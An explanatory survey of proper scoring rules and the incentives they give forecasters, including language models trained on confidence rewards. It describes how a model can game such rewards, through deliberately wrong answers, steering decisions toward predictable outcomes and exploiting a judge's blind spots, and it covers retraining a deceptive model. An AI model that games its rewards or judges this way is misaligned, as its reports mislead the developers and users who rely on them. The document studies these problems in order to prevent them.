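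Sometimes a developer wants the model to abstain when it is unsure, for example to avoid spreading falsehoods. For a cutoff s, Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting f(s) from the reward for right answers and g(s) from the reward for wrong ones. But with correctness plus the Brier score, this rewards an honest attempt more than a deliberately wrong answer only when p exceeds 2s, not s. The honest attempt has an expected reward of (p − s)², while the deliberately wrong answer, given with confidence 0, earns s². A simpler solution is to keep the original rewards and give s² for an explicit "I don't know". An honest attempt earns p² on average, so the model should abstain exactly when p is below s.

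### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Another way to prevent hacking is to keep the confidence reward from affecting the answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DCPO. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with its reasoning, an answer and then a confidence. The training algorithm compares the eight on correctness alone to adjust the reasoning and answer, then compares them on a separate confidence reward to adjust only the tokens that state the confidence. A deliberately wrong answer therefore loses the correctness reward and gains nothing in return.

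Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged its results over five mathematics benchmarks. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. A single reward combining correctness and the Brier score gave a similar calibration error of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy. Training on correctness alone gave 60.4% accuracy, or 57.4% when the model also had to state a confidence. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the calibration error to 0.258.

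They attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident, calibration requires lowering its confidence. But if it is also more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a change that makes right answers more likely tends to raise its confidence.

The combined reward lost accuracy mainly on hard problems. On MATH-500, where the models were right about 90% of the time, DCPO and the combined reward were equally accurate. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, DCPO scored 41.6% and the combined reward 32.8%. This also fits the design of the combined reward, which gives a right answer only slightly more than a wrong one when the reported confidence is low.

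Damani and colleagues found much less of a conflict. They also tried a version of separation in which they took the model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, about the same as with the combined reward, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.08 compared with 0.03. Separation reliably removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but whether it works better than a safe combined reward seems to depend on the task and the training method.

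Even with separation, the confidence reward can be improper. Ma and colleagues prove that their design leads to calibrated confidence if the score is strictly proper, but Tan and colleagues point out that the reward Ma and colleagues used isn't. That reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer is right (1 or 0) and the share of the eight answers that are right. Suppose the two have equal weight and about 70% of the model's answers to a question are right. The target is then about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, its best report is 0.85, because minimising the average distance means choosing the more likely target.

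One version used only the correctness of the individual answer, which made its reward the linear score. That score should push every confidence to 0 or 1, yet the calibration error was only 0.138. Either training stopped well short of the optimum, or the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones well enough for extreme confidences to be roughly accurate.

Squaring the distance would correct the example, since the average target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70. But it wouldn't make every report honest. If a model is 90% sure of one answer to a question it gets right 60% of the time, the average target is 0.75, so the reward would pull its stated confidence down towards 60%. To get the model's credence in that particular answer, a developer has to use a strictly proper rule that scores the confidence against whether that answer is correct, and nothing else. This makes the training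 signal noisier.

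## Reports that change what they predict

A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods before their savings lose value, and the extra spending pushes prices up. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads. In cases like these, the forecaster's credence depends on what she reports. Let f(r) be her credence in the event given that she has reported r. The proofs of propriety assume that f(r) is the same number p for every r.

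If her report affects the event, it is honest only if f(r) = r, which makes r a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because a curve that runs from r = 0 to r = 1 and stays between 0 and 1 must meet the diagonal. Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative, a term Perdomo and others introduced in 2020.

### The best report can miss the only fixed point

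Suppose that a popular analyst publishes the probability that a new games console will sell out in its first week. The higher her forecast, the more people hurry to buy one, so that f(r) = 0.42 + 0.3r. The only fixed point is 0.6. Under the Brier score, her expected loss is

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

A forecaster who can't influence the outcome can reduce only the first term, the loss from misreporting. The analyst can also reduce the second, the loss from uncertainty, because a higher report makes a sell-out more likely and moves her credence further from one half. Her best report is 0.675, which raises her credence to 0.6225.

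If buyers pay more attention to her, so that f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, the only fixed point is still 0.6. Her best report is then 1, although she believes a sell-out would be only 80% likely after that report.

| f(r) | Report | Credence after the report | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 + 0.3r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | −0.240 |
| 0.42 + 0.3r | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.003 | 0.235 | −0.238 |
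| 0.3 + 0.5r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | −0.240 |
| 0.3 + 0.5r | 1 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.160 | −0.200 |

With the stronger influence, her expected score is 0.1r − 0.3. This rises linearly with r, so she does best by reporting the end of the scale, r = 1, as she would under the linear score.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also considers forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely. If a forecaster says that a candidate is nearly certain to win, the candidate's supporters may stay at home. In Chan's model, an extreme report pulls the probability towards one half. A candidate who would have an 80% chance without any forecast has a chance of 0.8 − 1.2(r − ½)² after a report of r. The fixed point, where the report equals the resulting chance, is about 0.73. But the best report under the Brier score is about 0.68, and the forecaster's credence is then 0.76.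 Understating the candidate's chances keeps more supporters voting, which makes the result easier to predict.

### How far the report can miss

For any smooth, strictly proper rule, the forecaster's expected score is G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r). At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero, which gives

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

This has the same form as the shift that a side term causes. The slope f′(r) is the rate at which the chance of the event rises with her report. G′(r) equals S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), which is how much better she scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. The score therefore gives her a stake in whether the event happens, and she can influence that through her report.

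By the formula, such a report is honest only if f′(r) or G′(r) is zero. Under the Brier score, G′(r) is zero only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point. Reports of 0 and 1 are exceptions. For example, a report of 1 can be honest if it makes the event certain.

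They also find that, under the Brier score with two outcomes, the report can differ from the resulting credence by at most half the steepest slope of f. For example, if raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the chance of the event by 2, the slope is 0.2 and the error can reach 10 percentage points. The error is that large when the fixed point is 0.875, because the best report is then 1 and the resulting credence is 0.9. In simulations where f was a straight line, the worst errors matched the limit for slopes up to 0.5.

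Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random patterns of influence for five outcomes, 948 of which gave a result within the time limit. The average distance between the reported and resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as getting two of the five probabilities wrong by 7 percentage points each. This shows that large errors don't depend on specially chosen examples, but random patterns are poor evidence of how strongly real forecasts influence events.

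### Scoring rules that reduce the error

With two outcomes, a payer can make the error as small as he likes by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G(r) = e^(Kr), this ratio is 1/K. With K = 30, the analyst with the weaker influence reports 0.614 when her credence is 0.604.

However, the weight m(r) is then proportional to e^(30r), so a small misstatement near two thirds lowers her expected score about 150 times as much as the same misstatement near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained on such a rule might predict much worse near one half, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one part of the scale and a few cents in another. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

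With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the influence's strength. A rough geometric argument suggests why. With three outcomes, the possible reports form a triangle, and G is a surface above it. If moving a report along one of the surface's contour lines pushes the outcome probabilities uphill, the error is roughly the strength of the influence times the contour line's radius of curvature. An exponential G steepens the surface but doesn't bend its contour lines more tightly, and a convex surface over a triangle can't have tightly curved contour lines everywhere.

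### Forecasters that ignore their own influence

Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run has three fixed points. After a newspaper's AI tells depositors that the probability of a run is r, the chance of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

which equals r at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the AI maximises its expected Brier score, it reports 1. The chance of a run is then about 95%, and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9. The exponential rule would keep the report close to a fixed point, but it would favour the one at 0.9. Its mirror image, with G(r) = e^(−Kr), would favour the one at 0.1, so a payer who used either would also be choosing how likely a run should be.

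A forecaster can also treat the chance of a run as given. Suppose that after each report, the AI learns from many similar banks how often runs followed that report, and reports that frequency next. Each report is then f of the previous one, so the reports can settle only at a fixed point. The analyst with the stronger influence would likewise go from 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and approach 0.6.

In the bank example, later reports approach 0.1 if the first report is below 0.6 and 0.9 if it is above 0.6. Both fixed points are honest forecasts, but the bank probably survives at one and fails at the other. Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage in a process that doesn't select the fixed point for any purpose. But an arbitrary starting point can lead to the worse fixed point as easily as to the better one.

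Related results hold for several other processes. Under suitable conditions, repeated gradient descent leads to fixed points if each step takes the current outcome probabilities as given. A prediction market ends close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on the price.

Training a model on historical data also treats the outcomes as fixed, because they happened before the model made its forecasts. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways a model could still come to exploit its influence on outcomes. The model might search among possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models with the best records, including those that improved their records by influencing events. A model trained only on past events might generalise badly once its forecasts can affect the outcome. Hudson presents these as possibilities,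 without evidence that deployed models behave this way.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Chan suggests auditing forecasters, as a court might subpoena a bank's documents to find out whether the bank misreported a figure. In the model, an audit is more likely to catch a report the further the report is from p, the probability the event would have without the forecast's influence. If the expected penalty is c(r − p)², the analyst with the weaker influence reports 0.621 when c is 1 and 0.606 when c is 5, instead of 0.675. No finite penalty brings her report all the way to 0.6 while she also receives a Brier score. If she receives a fixed fee instead, her report affects her payoff only through the penalty, so she reports 0.6.

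Chan acknowledges that such an audit requires some knowledge of p, and that it is unclear how it would penalise an algorithm. The audit can also enforce the wrong report. In the election example, p is 0.8, but a report of 0.8 lowers the candidate's chance to 0.69. An audit would therefore penalise a forecaster for reporting the fixed point, 0.73, which is the only report that would be accurate once voters had read it.

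Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose subtracting an estimate of the loss from uncertainty. This requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If a forecaster reports r for n cases and the event happens in a fraction q of them, her loss is

(r − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

For independent cases, the average value of this expression is exactly (r − f(r))², even when n = 2. She therefore does best to report a fixed point, and if there are several, she has no reason to prefer any of them. The method suits a forecast that covers many patients or many similar loans, but a payer can't use it for a single election or a single bank.

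### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes there is no fixed point to report. In another example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents those infections. If the forecaster reports more than one half, the infections don't happen, and if she reports one half or less, they do. Because f jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, it never meets the diagonal.

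The forecaster can avoid this by giving one probability for each policy. She reports that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it, which remains true whichever policy the officials choose. This works if her forecast affects infections only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that if someone knows only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the stated conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome. They admit that assuming every path is blocked may be hard to justify in practice. For example, people who read an alarming forecast may stay at home before any official acts.

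The conditions also have to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants, without specifying the dish. If a forecaster predicts a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap and make the prediction come true. Specifying the dish prevents this but makes the list of options much longer. Hudson shows that the professor can halve the options at each step, so finding the best of 1,000 meals takes about ten comparisons. This result relies on Hudson's own scoring method, because forecasters have a new incentive to misreport when someone uses their conditional forecasts to choose what to do.

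### Scoring only the chosen option

Suppose a company can run one of two advertising campaigns and will choose the one its expert says is more likely to succeed. Her credence in success is 0.5 for campaign A and 0.25 for campaign B. If she reports both honestly, the company runs A and she expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she reports 0.2 for A, the company runs B and she expects −0.19. The company never tests her false forecast for A, because A never runs.

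These numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), who prove that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives the expert the right incentives when the company always picks the option with the highest reported chance of success.

They also constructed an asymmetric rule that does. It pays 2r − r² if the chosen campaign succeeds and −r² if it fails, which is the Brier score plus 1 for success. A language model rewarded with 1 for a correct answer plus a Brier score for its stated confidence faces the same rule. An expert who reports honestly expects p², or 0.25 from campaign A and 0.06 from campaign B, so she wants the company to run A.

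The expert still has no strict incentive to report honestly about B, as long as she reports a lower probability for B than for A. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) recount a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this limitation applies to every deterministic way of choosing. The limitation matters if the company wants to know how good its second choice was.

When there are more than two outcomes, the payer needs to know how much each is worth to the company. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the payer reward the expert in proportion to the value the company receives. The expert then wants the company to make the best choice, but all forecasts that lead to that choice earn her the same amount. Boeken and colleagues add a strictly proper score that is too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two options, so the payer needs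 to know a lower limit on that difference. Hudson objects that people often can't say what every outcome is worth to them, and that an outcome may change their values or their ability to report them honestly. An expert may also have her own interest in the choice, a problem that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* addresses with compensation payments.

### Choosing at random

The company can give the expert a strict incentive on both campaigns if it sometimes runs the one that looks worse. Chen, Kash and others showed that it should then divide the score by the probability with which it chose that campaign. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that this makes the expected score independent of those probabilities. If the company runs the more promising campaign with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an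 honest expert expects

0.9 × (−0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.19/0.1) = −0.44.

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of her expected scores on the two campaigns. She can still influence which campaign the company runs, but she can't improve her expected score by doing so.

In this example, running the worse campaign one time in ten lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. A smaller probability reduces that loss but makes the payments vary more, since the score for a campaign with a 1% chance of running is multiplied by 100. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that training a model with very small probabilities takes a great deal of data. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still lists random choice among all available actions as a known remedy, along with compensation rules and scores based on outcomes that the payer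 observes before deciding.

Having several experts can make the problem worse. In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed, each trader can replace the current forecasts with her own. She receives the score of her forecasts minus the score of the ones she replaced. Suppose the company uses Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, and the market's current forecasts are a 0.8 chance of success for campaign A and 0.3 for campaign B. A trader believes the chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If she corrects B's forecast to 0.75, the company runs A and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 0.81, the company runs B and she expects to earn about 0.20. (Chen and Kash's text gives about 0.15, but the rule yields 0.20.) A later trader with the same credences has nothing to gain by correcting the 0.81.

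Othman and Sandholm show that every scoring rule leaves such an opportunity when the market always picks the option with the highest forecast. Chen and Kash consider paying a trader her full score instead of the improvement. This removes the opportunity, but the company pays more for every trader it treats this way.

### Competing predictors

Hudson's own remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other. Each receives its score on the chosen option minus the average score of the others, as in Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule. All the predictors score better on an option that is easy to predict, so none of them gains an advantage by steering the company towards it.

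Suppose that the company acts on the most optimistic forecast for each campaign, and that two predictors know the true chances, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. If both report 0.2 for A so that the company will run B, their scores are equal and each receives 0. If one of them instead reports 0.5 for A, the company runs A, and that predictor expects to beat its rival by (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. A predictor can also gain by correcting a forecast that is too optimistic. If both report 0.9 for B and one corrects its forecast, the company still runs B, and that predictor expects to outscore the other.

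Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the company takes the best option and all predictors report honestly about it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The predictors may still misreport rejected options, though not so badly that a rival could profit by getting the company to choose one of them. Another decision rule makes them honest about every option by choosing one they disagree on whenever one exists. But if the predictors make even slight errors, this rule picks an option at random.

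Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training accounted for how each prediction changed the decision. A model trained on its own score learned to steer decisions towards predictable actions. Its forecasts for the chosen actions were the most accurate, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision maker's payoff stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and payoff both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two differing predictions from one model removed steering it had already learned, and did so faster than training that ignored the model's influence.

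The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they don't, a predictor may prefer the option it knows more about than its rival does. Suppose one predictor has credences of 0.70 in A's success and 0.65 in B's, and its rival reports 0.60 and 0.30. If the first predictor reports honestly, the company runs A, and the predictor expects to win by 0.01. If it lowers its report for A to 0.60, the company runs B, and the predictor expects to win by 0.12. Hudson's experiments produced differing predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single model, and zero-sum training still worked. But two versions of one model probably differ much less in what they know than two separately trained models or two human experts do.

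## Outcomes that are misjudged or never observed

To pay a score, the payer has to learn what happened, and often he relies on someone else's judgement. Suppose a fact-checker rules on a claim, and the payer scores a forecaster's report against the ruling. The checker says "yes" with probability a if the claim is true and with probability b if it is false. A forecaster with credence p in the claim expects a "yes" with probability

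v = pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p.

Under any strictly proper rule, her best report is v, her honest probability that the claim will be judged true, although the payer asked for her probability that it is true. With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p = 0.8, she reports 0.76. Even if she is certain that the claim is false, she reports 0.2.

A payer who knows a and b can work backwards from 0.76 to (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.8. This assumes that the forecaster knows the same error rates and has done the arithmetic. He can avoid that assumption by correcting the score instead. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from any strictly proper score S and pay

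- [(1 − b)S(r, 1) − (1 − a)S(r, 0)]/(a − b) after a "yes",
- [aS(r, 0) − bS(r, 1)]/(a − b) after a "no".

With the Brier score and the error rates above, a report of 0.8 scores 0.046 if the checker says "yes" and −0.811 if the checker says "no". If the claim is true, the checker says "yes" 90% of the time, so the average score is −0.04, the ordinary Brier score for a report of 0.8 on a true claim. If the claim is false, the average is −0.64, which is also the ordinary score. The forecaster therefore does best to report her credence, and she doesn't need to know a or b to do so.

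The correction makes payments more variable. The gap between the two payments is 1/(a − b) times the gap between the original scores, which here makes it 0.86 instead of 0.60. If the checker were right only 55% of the time on both true and false claims, the gap would be ten times the original. If a equals b, the verdict carries no information, so no correction is possible.

### Errors the agent can foresee

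Suppose the checker never errs on short claims, but says "yes" to 80% of true long claims and 40% of false ones. If half of the true claims and half of the false ones are long, the average rates of "yes" are still 0.9 for true claims and 0.2 for false ones. If the payer corrects with these averages, the best report is (v − 0.2)/0.7, where v is now the chance of a "yes" on the particular claim.

| Credence | Best report, short claim | Best report, long claim |
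|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Each pair of reports averages to the credence, but none of the six reports equals it. The payer can fix this by using separate error rates for short and long claims, unless the forecaster knows the checker's weaknesses better than the payer does. A language model trained at length against one judge could have this advantage, for example if it has learned which kinds of mistake the judge overlooks or that the judge favours confident wording.

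### Estimating error rates without the truth

A payer who doesn't know the error rates can sometimes estimate them from agreement among raters. Liu and Chen give each question to three people and assume that, once the truth is fixed, their answers are independent. If a share P of the claims is true, and a and b are the raters' average rates, then

- one rater says "yes" with frequency Pa + (1 − P)b,
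- two raters both say "yes" with frequency Pa² + (1 − P)b²,
- all three say "yes" with frequency Pa³ + (1 − P)b³.

The payer observes these frequencies and solves for P, a and b, which gives two solutions. For example, frequencies of 62%, 50% and 44% fit P = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, but they also fit P = 0.4, a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, where the raters usually say the opposite of the truth. To choose between them, the payer also has to know whether more than half of the claims are true. He can then use one rater's answer as the noisy verdict for scoring another's.

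Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgements and on data from a forecasting competition. They found that it ranked people much as scores based on the truth did. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a forecasting project that used the method for scientific claims that would never resolve. However, *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that the corrected score is guaranteed to be unbiased only in the limit of many questions and many forecasters.

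The independence assumption matters more than the sample size. If the raters have all read the same mistaken article, they agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. The equations then measure how reliably each rater repeats the article, and a forecaster scores best by predicting what the article says.

### Questions that may never resolve

Some questions resolve only in certain circumstances. Suppose that a forecaster has a credence of 0.5 that a company is hiding losses. If it is, there is a 60% chance that an investigation will prove it. If it isn't, there is only a 20% chance that an investigation will clear it. The payer applies a proper score if the question resolves and pays nothing otherwise. More generally, let s₁ be the chance that the question resolves if the answer is yes, and s₀ the chance if the answer is no. The expected score is

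ps₁S(r, 1) + (1 − p)s₀S(r, 0),

and the best report is

r = ps₁/[ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀].

This is her credence conditional on the question resolving, which in the example is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If no investigation could ever clear the company, she would do best to report 1 for any credence above zero.

A payer who knows the ratio s₁/s₀ can divide it out of the reported odds. He can also make the two chances equal by thoroughly investigating a random tenth of the companies, which restores the honest report but weakens the incentive. Neither remedy works if the report affects whether the question resolves. For example, if he investigates only companies with reports above 0.3, a forecaster paid the Brier score can report 0.3, avoid an investigation and get 0. If she is uncertain, that is better than any score she could expect from an investigation.

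Forecasts of what will happen under a policy usually resolve only if someone adopts the policy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that works but is politically possible only when many people are dying. A market can then correctly forecast higher mortality with the measure than without it. A reader who attributes the difference to the measure would reject a measure that saves lives.

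### Scoring one rater against another

A question such as whether a product is good may never receive a verdict. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), instead use each rater's report to predict another's, a method they call peer prediction.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Each buyer has either a high or a low experience with it. The chance of a high experience is 85% with a good product and 45% with a bad one. Suppose Ann has a low experience. By Bayes's rule, her credence that the product is good falls to 0.21, and her credence that the next buyer, Bob, will have a high experience is 0.54. After a high experience, these figures would be 0.65 and 0.71.

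If the payer rewarded agreement, Ann would say "high", because Bob is more likely to say it. Instead, the payer asks only for her experience and computes the probability for Bob's answer himself. If she says "low", he enters 0.54 for "high" on her behalf, and if she says "high", he enters 0.71. He then applies the logarithmic score to Bob's answer. Ann's own probability for "high" is 0.54, so she expects a score of −0.69 from saying "low" and −0.75 from saying "high". Ann does best to be honest if Bob is, and the same holds for Bob, so honesty is an equilibrium.

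The payer has to know the probabilities in this example, and the raters have to share them. Suppose Ann had thought beforehand that the product was 90% likely to be good. After a low experience, she would still expect Bob to say "high" with probability 0.73. The payer would enter 0.54 if she said "low" and 0.71 if she said "high", so she would say "high" because 0.71 is closer to her own probability. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting such prior beliefs before the raters try the product.

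Ann may also have reason to expect Bob's opinion to differ from hers. For example, an economist on a review panel might judge a proposal weak but expect the computer scientists to like it. Miller and colleagues point out that no scoring function can then isolate her own opinion, because her expectation of the others' opinions also helps to predict their reports. They recommend asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view.

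Even with shared beliefs, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "high", nobody gains by saying anything else, and each rater gets ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters get −0.63 on average. The raters therefore earn more by agreeing on an answer in advance than by reporting their experiences, and the payer learns nothing. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which subjects reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one. The payer can remove the gain from colluding by making the raters pay one another's scores, so that the group as a whole can't profit.

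### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published a method that doesn't require the payer to know the raters' shared prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. Let xⱼ be the actual share that gives answer j, yⱼ the respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A respondent who gives answer k receives

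ln(xₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and α is a positive weight.

The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This favours honesty because someone who holds an opinion has some evidence that others hold it too, and so gives a higher estimate of how common it is than someone with the opposite opinion would. The second term is a logarithmic score for the predictions. It is at most zero, and an honest prediction maximises its expected value.

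Suppose a very large number of buyers rate the product in the earlier example. Those who had a low experience predict that 46% will say "low", and those who had a high experience predict 29%. Ann, who had a low experience, expects the first term to be 0.15 if she says "low" and −0.19 if she says "high".

Prelec's method still assumes that the respondents share a prior, reason by Bayes's rule and expect others to be honest. In its original form it also needs many respondents. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, each respondent receives 0. When α is 1, the scores of all respondents always add up to zero, so honest respondents also average 0, and the group's total is the same whether its members collude or answer honestly.

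### Markets that settle themselves

The truth serum collects opinions, but a payer may want one probability that combines what everyone knows. He could score each forecaster against another forecaster's probability, but this distorts reports in the same way as a noisy judge. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and each forecaster has one independent clue that is right 80% of the time. A forecaster whose clue says "yes" has a credence of 0.8. Her peer, who can't see her report, will say either 0.8 or 0.2, and she expects 0.61 on average. Under a logarithmic score against the peer's probability, her best report is therefore 0.61.

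The peer judges better with more clues. If he has five, her best report is 0.74, and if he has ten, it is 0.78.

If the peer does see her report, she has a different reason to misreport. In the extreme case where he copies her, she does best to report 0 or 1, because two confident forecasts that match score better than two hesitant ones. Srinivasan and colleagues show that enough additional independent clues remove this incentive too, because her report then has too little influence on his to make any available lie worthwhile.

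They use this result to design a prediction market that never needs the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. A forecaster who changed the market's probability of "yes" from q to r then receives

t ln(r/q) + (1 − t) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − q)],

where t is the last forecaster's probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too few clues separate them from the end. If the market closes with probability 4% after each report and the last five get the fee, any given forecaster has about an 82% chance of being paid by the formula. She can't know in advance which payment she will get, so she has a reason to be honest.

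Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the forecasters are risk-neutral, share a prior, and have sufficiently informative clues that are independent given the outcome. If everyone repeats the same probability, r equals q, so everyone receives zero, which is less than they expect to receive by reporting honestly. Forecasters could still all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The paper contains no experiments and describes the results of testing related mechanisms as mixed.

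### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to answers written by language models. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer B before and after reading another model's answer A. Answer A then earns

ln(probability of B given A) − ln(probability of B).

The second term doesn't depend on A, so the incentive is the same as in Ann's case. The score rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers, and the expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

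Qiu and colleagues used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the model on about 120,000 pairs by direct preference optimisation. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than having a judge model of either 0.135 billion or 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly. In separate evaluations, judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

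They prove that if all the models and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. When priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pools of models and experts are large and representative of the same population.

The theorem assumes that the expert's probabilities match how the other models actually answer. In the product example, if every model says "high" and the expert's probabilities reflect this, each model scores zero. But if the expert's probabilities still assume honest answers, each model scores ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, while honest answers score 0.015 on average. A developer who trains several models against a fixed expert could therefore reward them for converging on one answer.

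A misconception that the models share also helps to predict their answers, so the score can reward it. Models trained on similar text may share many misconceptions. The experiments started with a model trained to deceive, so they provide less evidence about non-deceptive errors that all the models make. The method also scores answers rather than stated probabilities, so a developer who wants a model's credence would still have to elicit it separately.

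## What training on a proper score produces

Training on a proper score may not produce a model that gives the best-scoring reports, even if the developer observes every outcome correctly and rewards nothing except the score. Propriety describes the best policy under a reward, where a policy is a model's whole pattern of responses. A training run makes a limited number of updates on a limited set of questions, so it may reach a different policy.

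One reason is noise. Suppose an event happens in 70% of similar cases. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.7 beats a report of 0.8 by 0.01 on average. But in any single case, the report of 0.8 scores 0.05 better if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't, so the worse report scores better 70% of the time. The average difference is two standard errors from zero only after about 340 such cases. Sampling more reports on the same question doesn't reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

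Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list noisy outcomes among the main obstacles to training forecasters. They add that a model can earn reward without learning to reason well more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. If 28.5% of events happen, a model that always reports 0.5 has an average Brier loss of 0.25, while a model that has learned only the base rate and always reports 0.285 has a loss of 0.204.

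Repeating questions during training creates a different problem. Each question in a training set has one recorded outcome, so a model scores best on that set by memorising the outcomes and reporting 0 or 1. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting. They therefore showed the model each question only once, in chronological order.

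### One model, five proper rules

Turtel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which strictly proper rule a developer uses. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and stated a probability.

Five versions were trained with the same data and settings but different scoring rules. Three used the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, respectively. The other two used rules from the family that Merkle and Steyvers studied, one with weight proportional to q(1 − q)⁷, which puts most weight on low probabilities, and one with weight proportional to q⁷(1 − q)⁷, which puts most weight on probabilities near one half.

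| Training rule | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Weight near one half | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

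Models trained with each of the five rules did better than the untrained model. Training with the Brier rule reduced the loss by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031).

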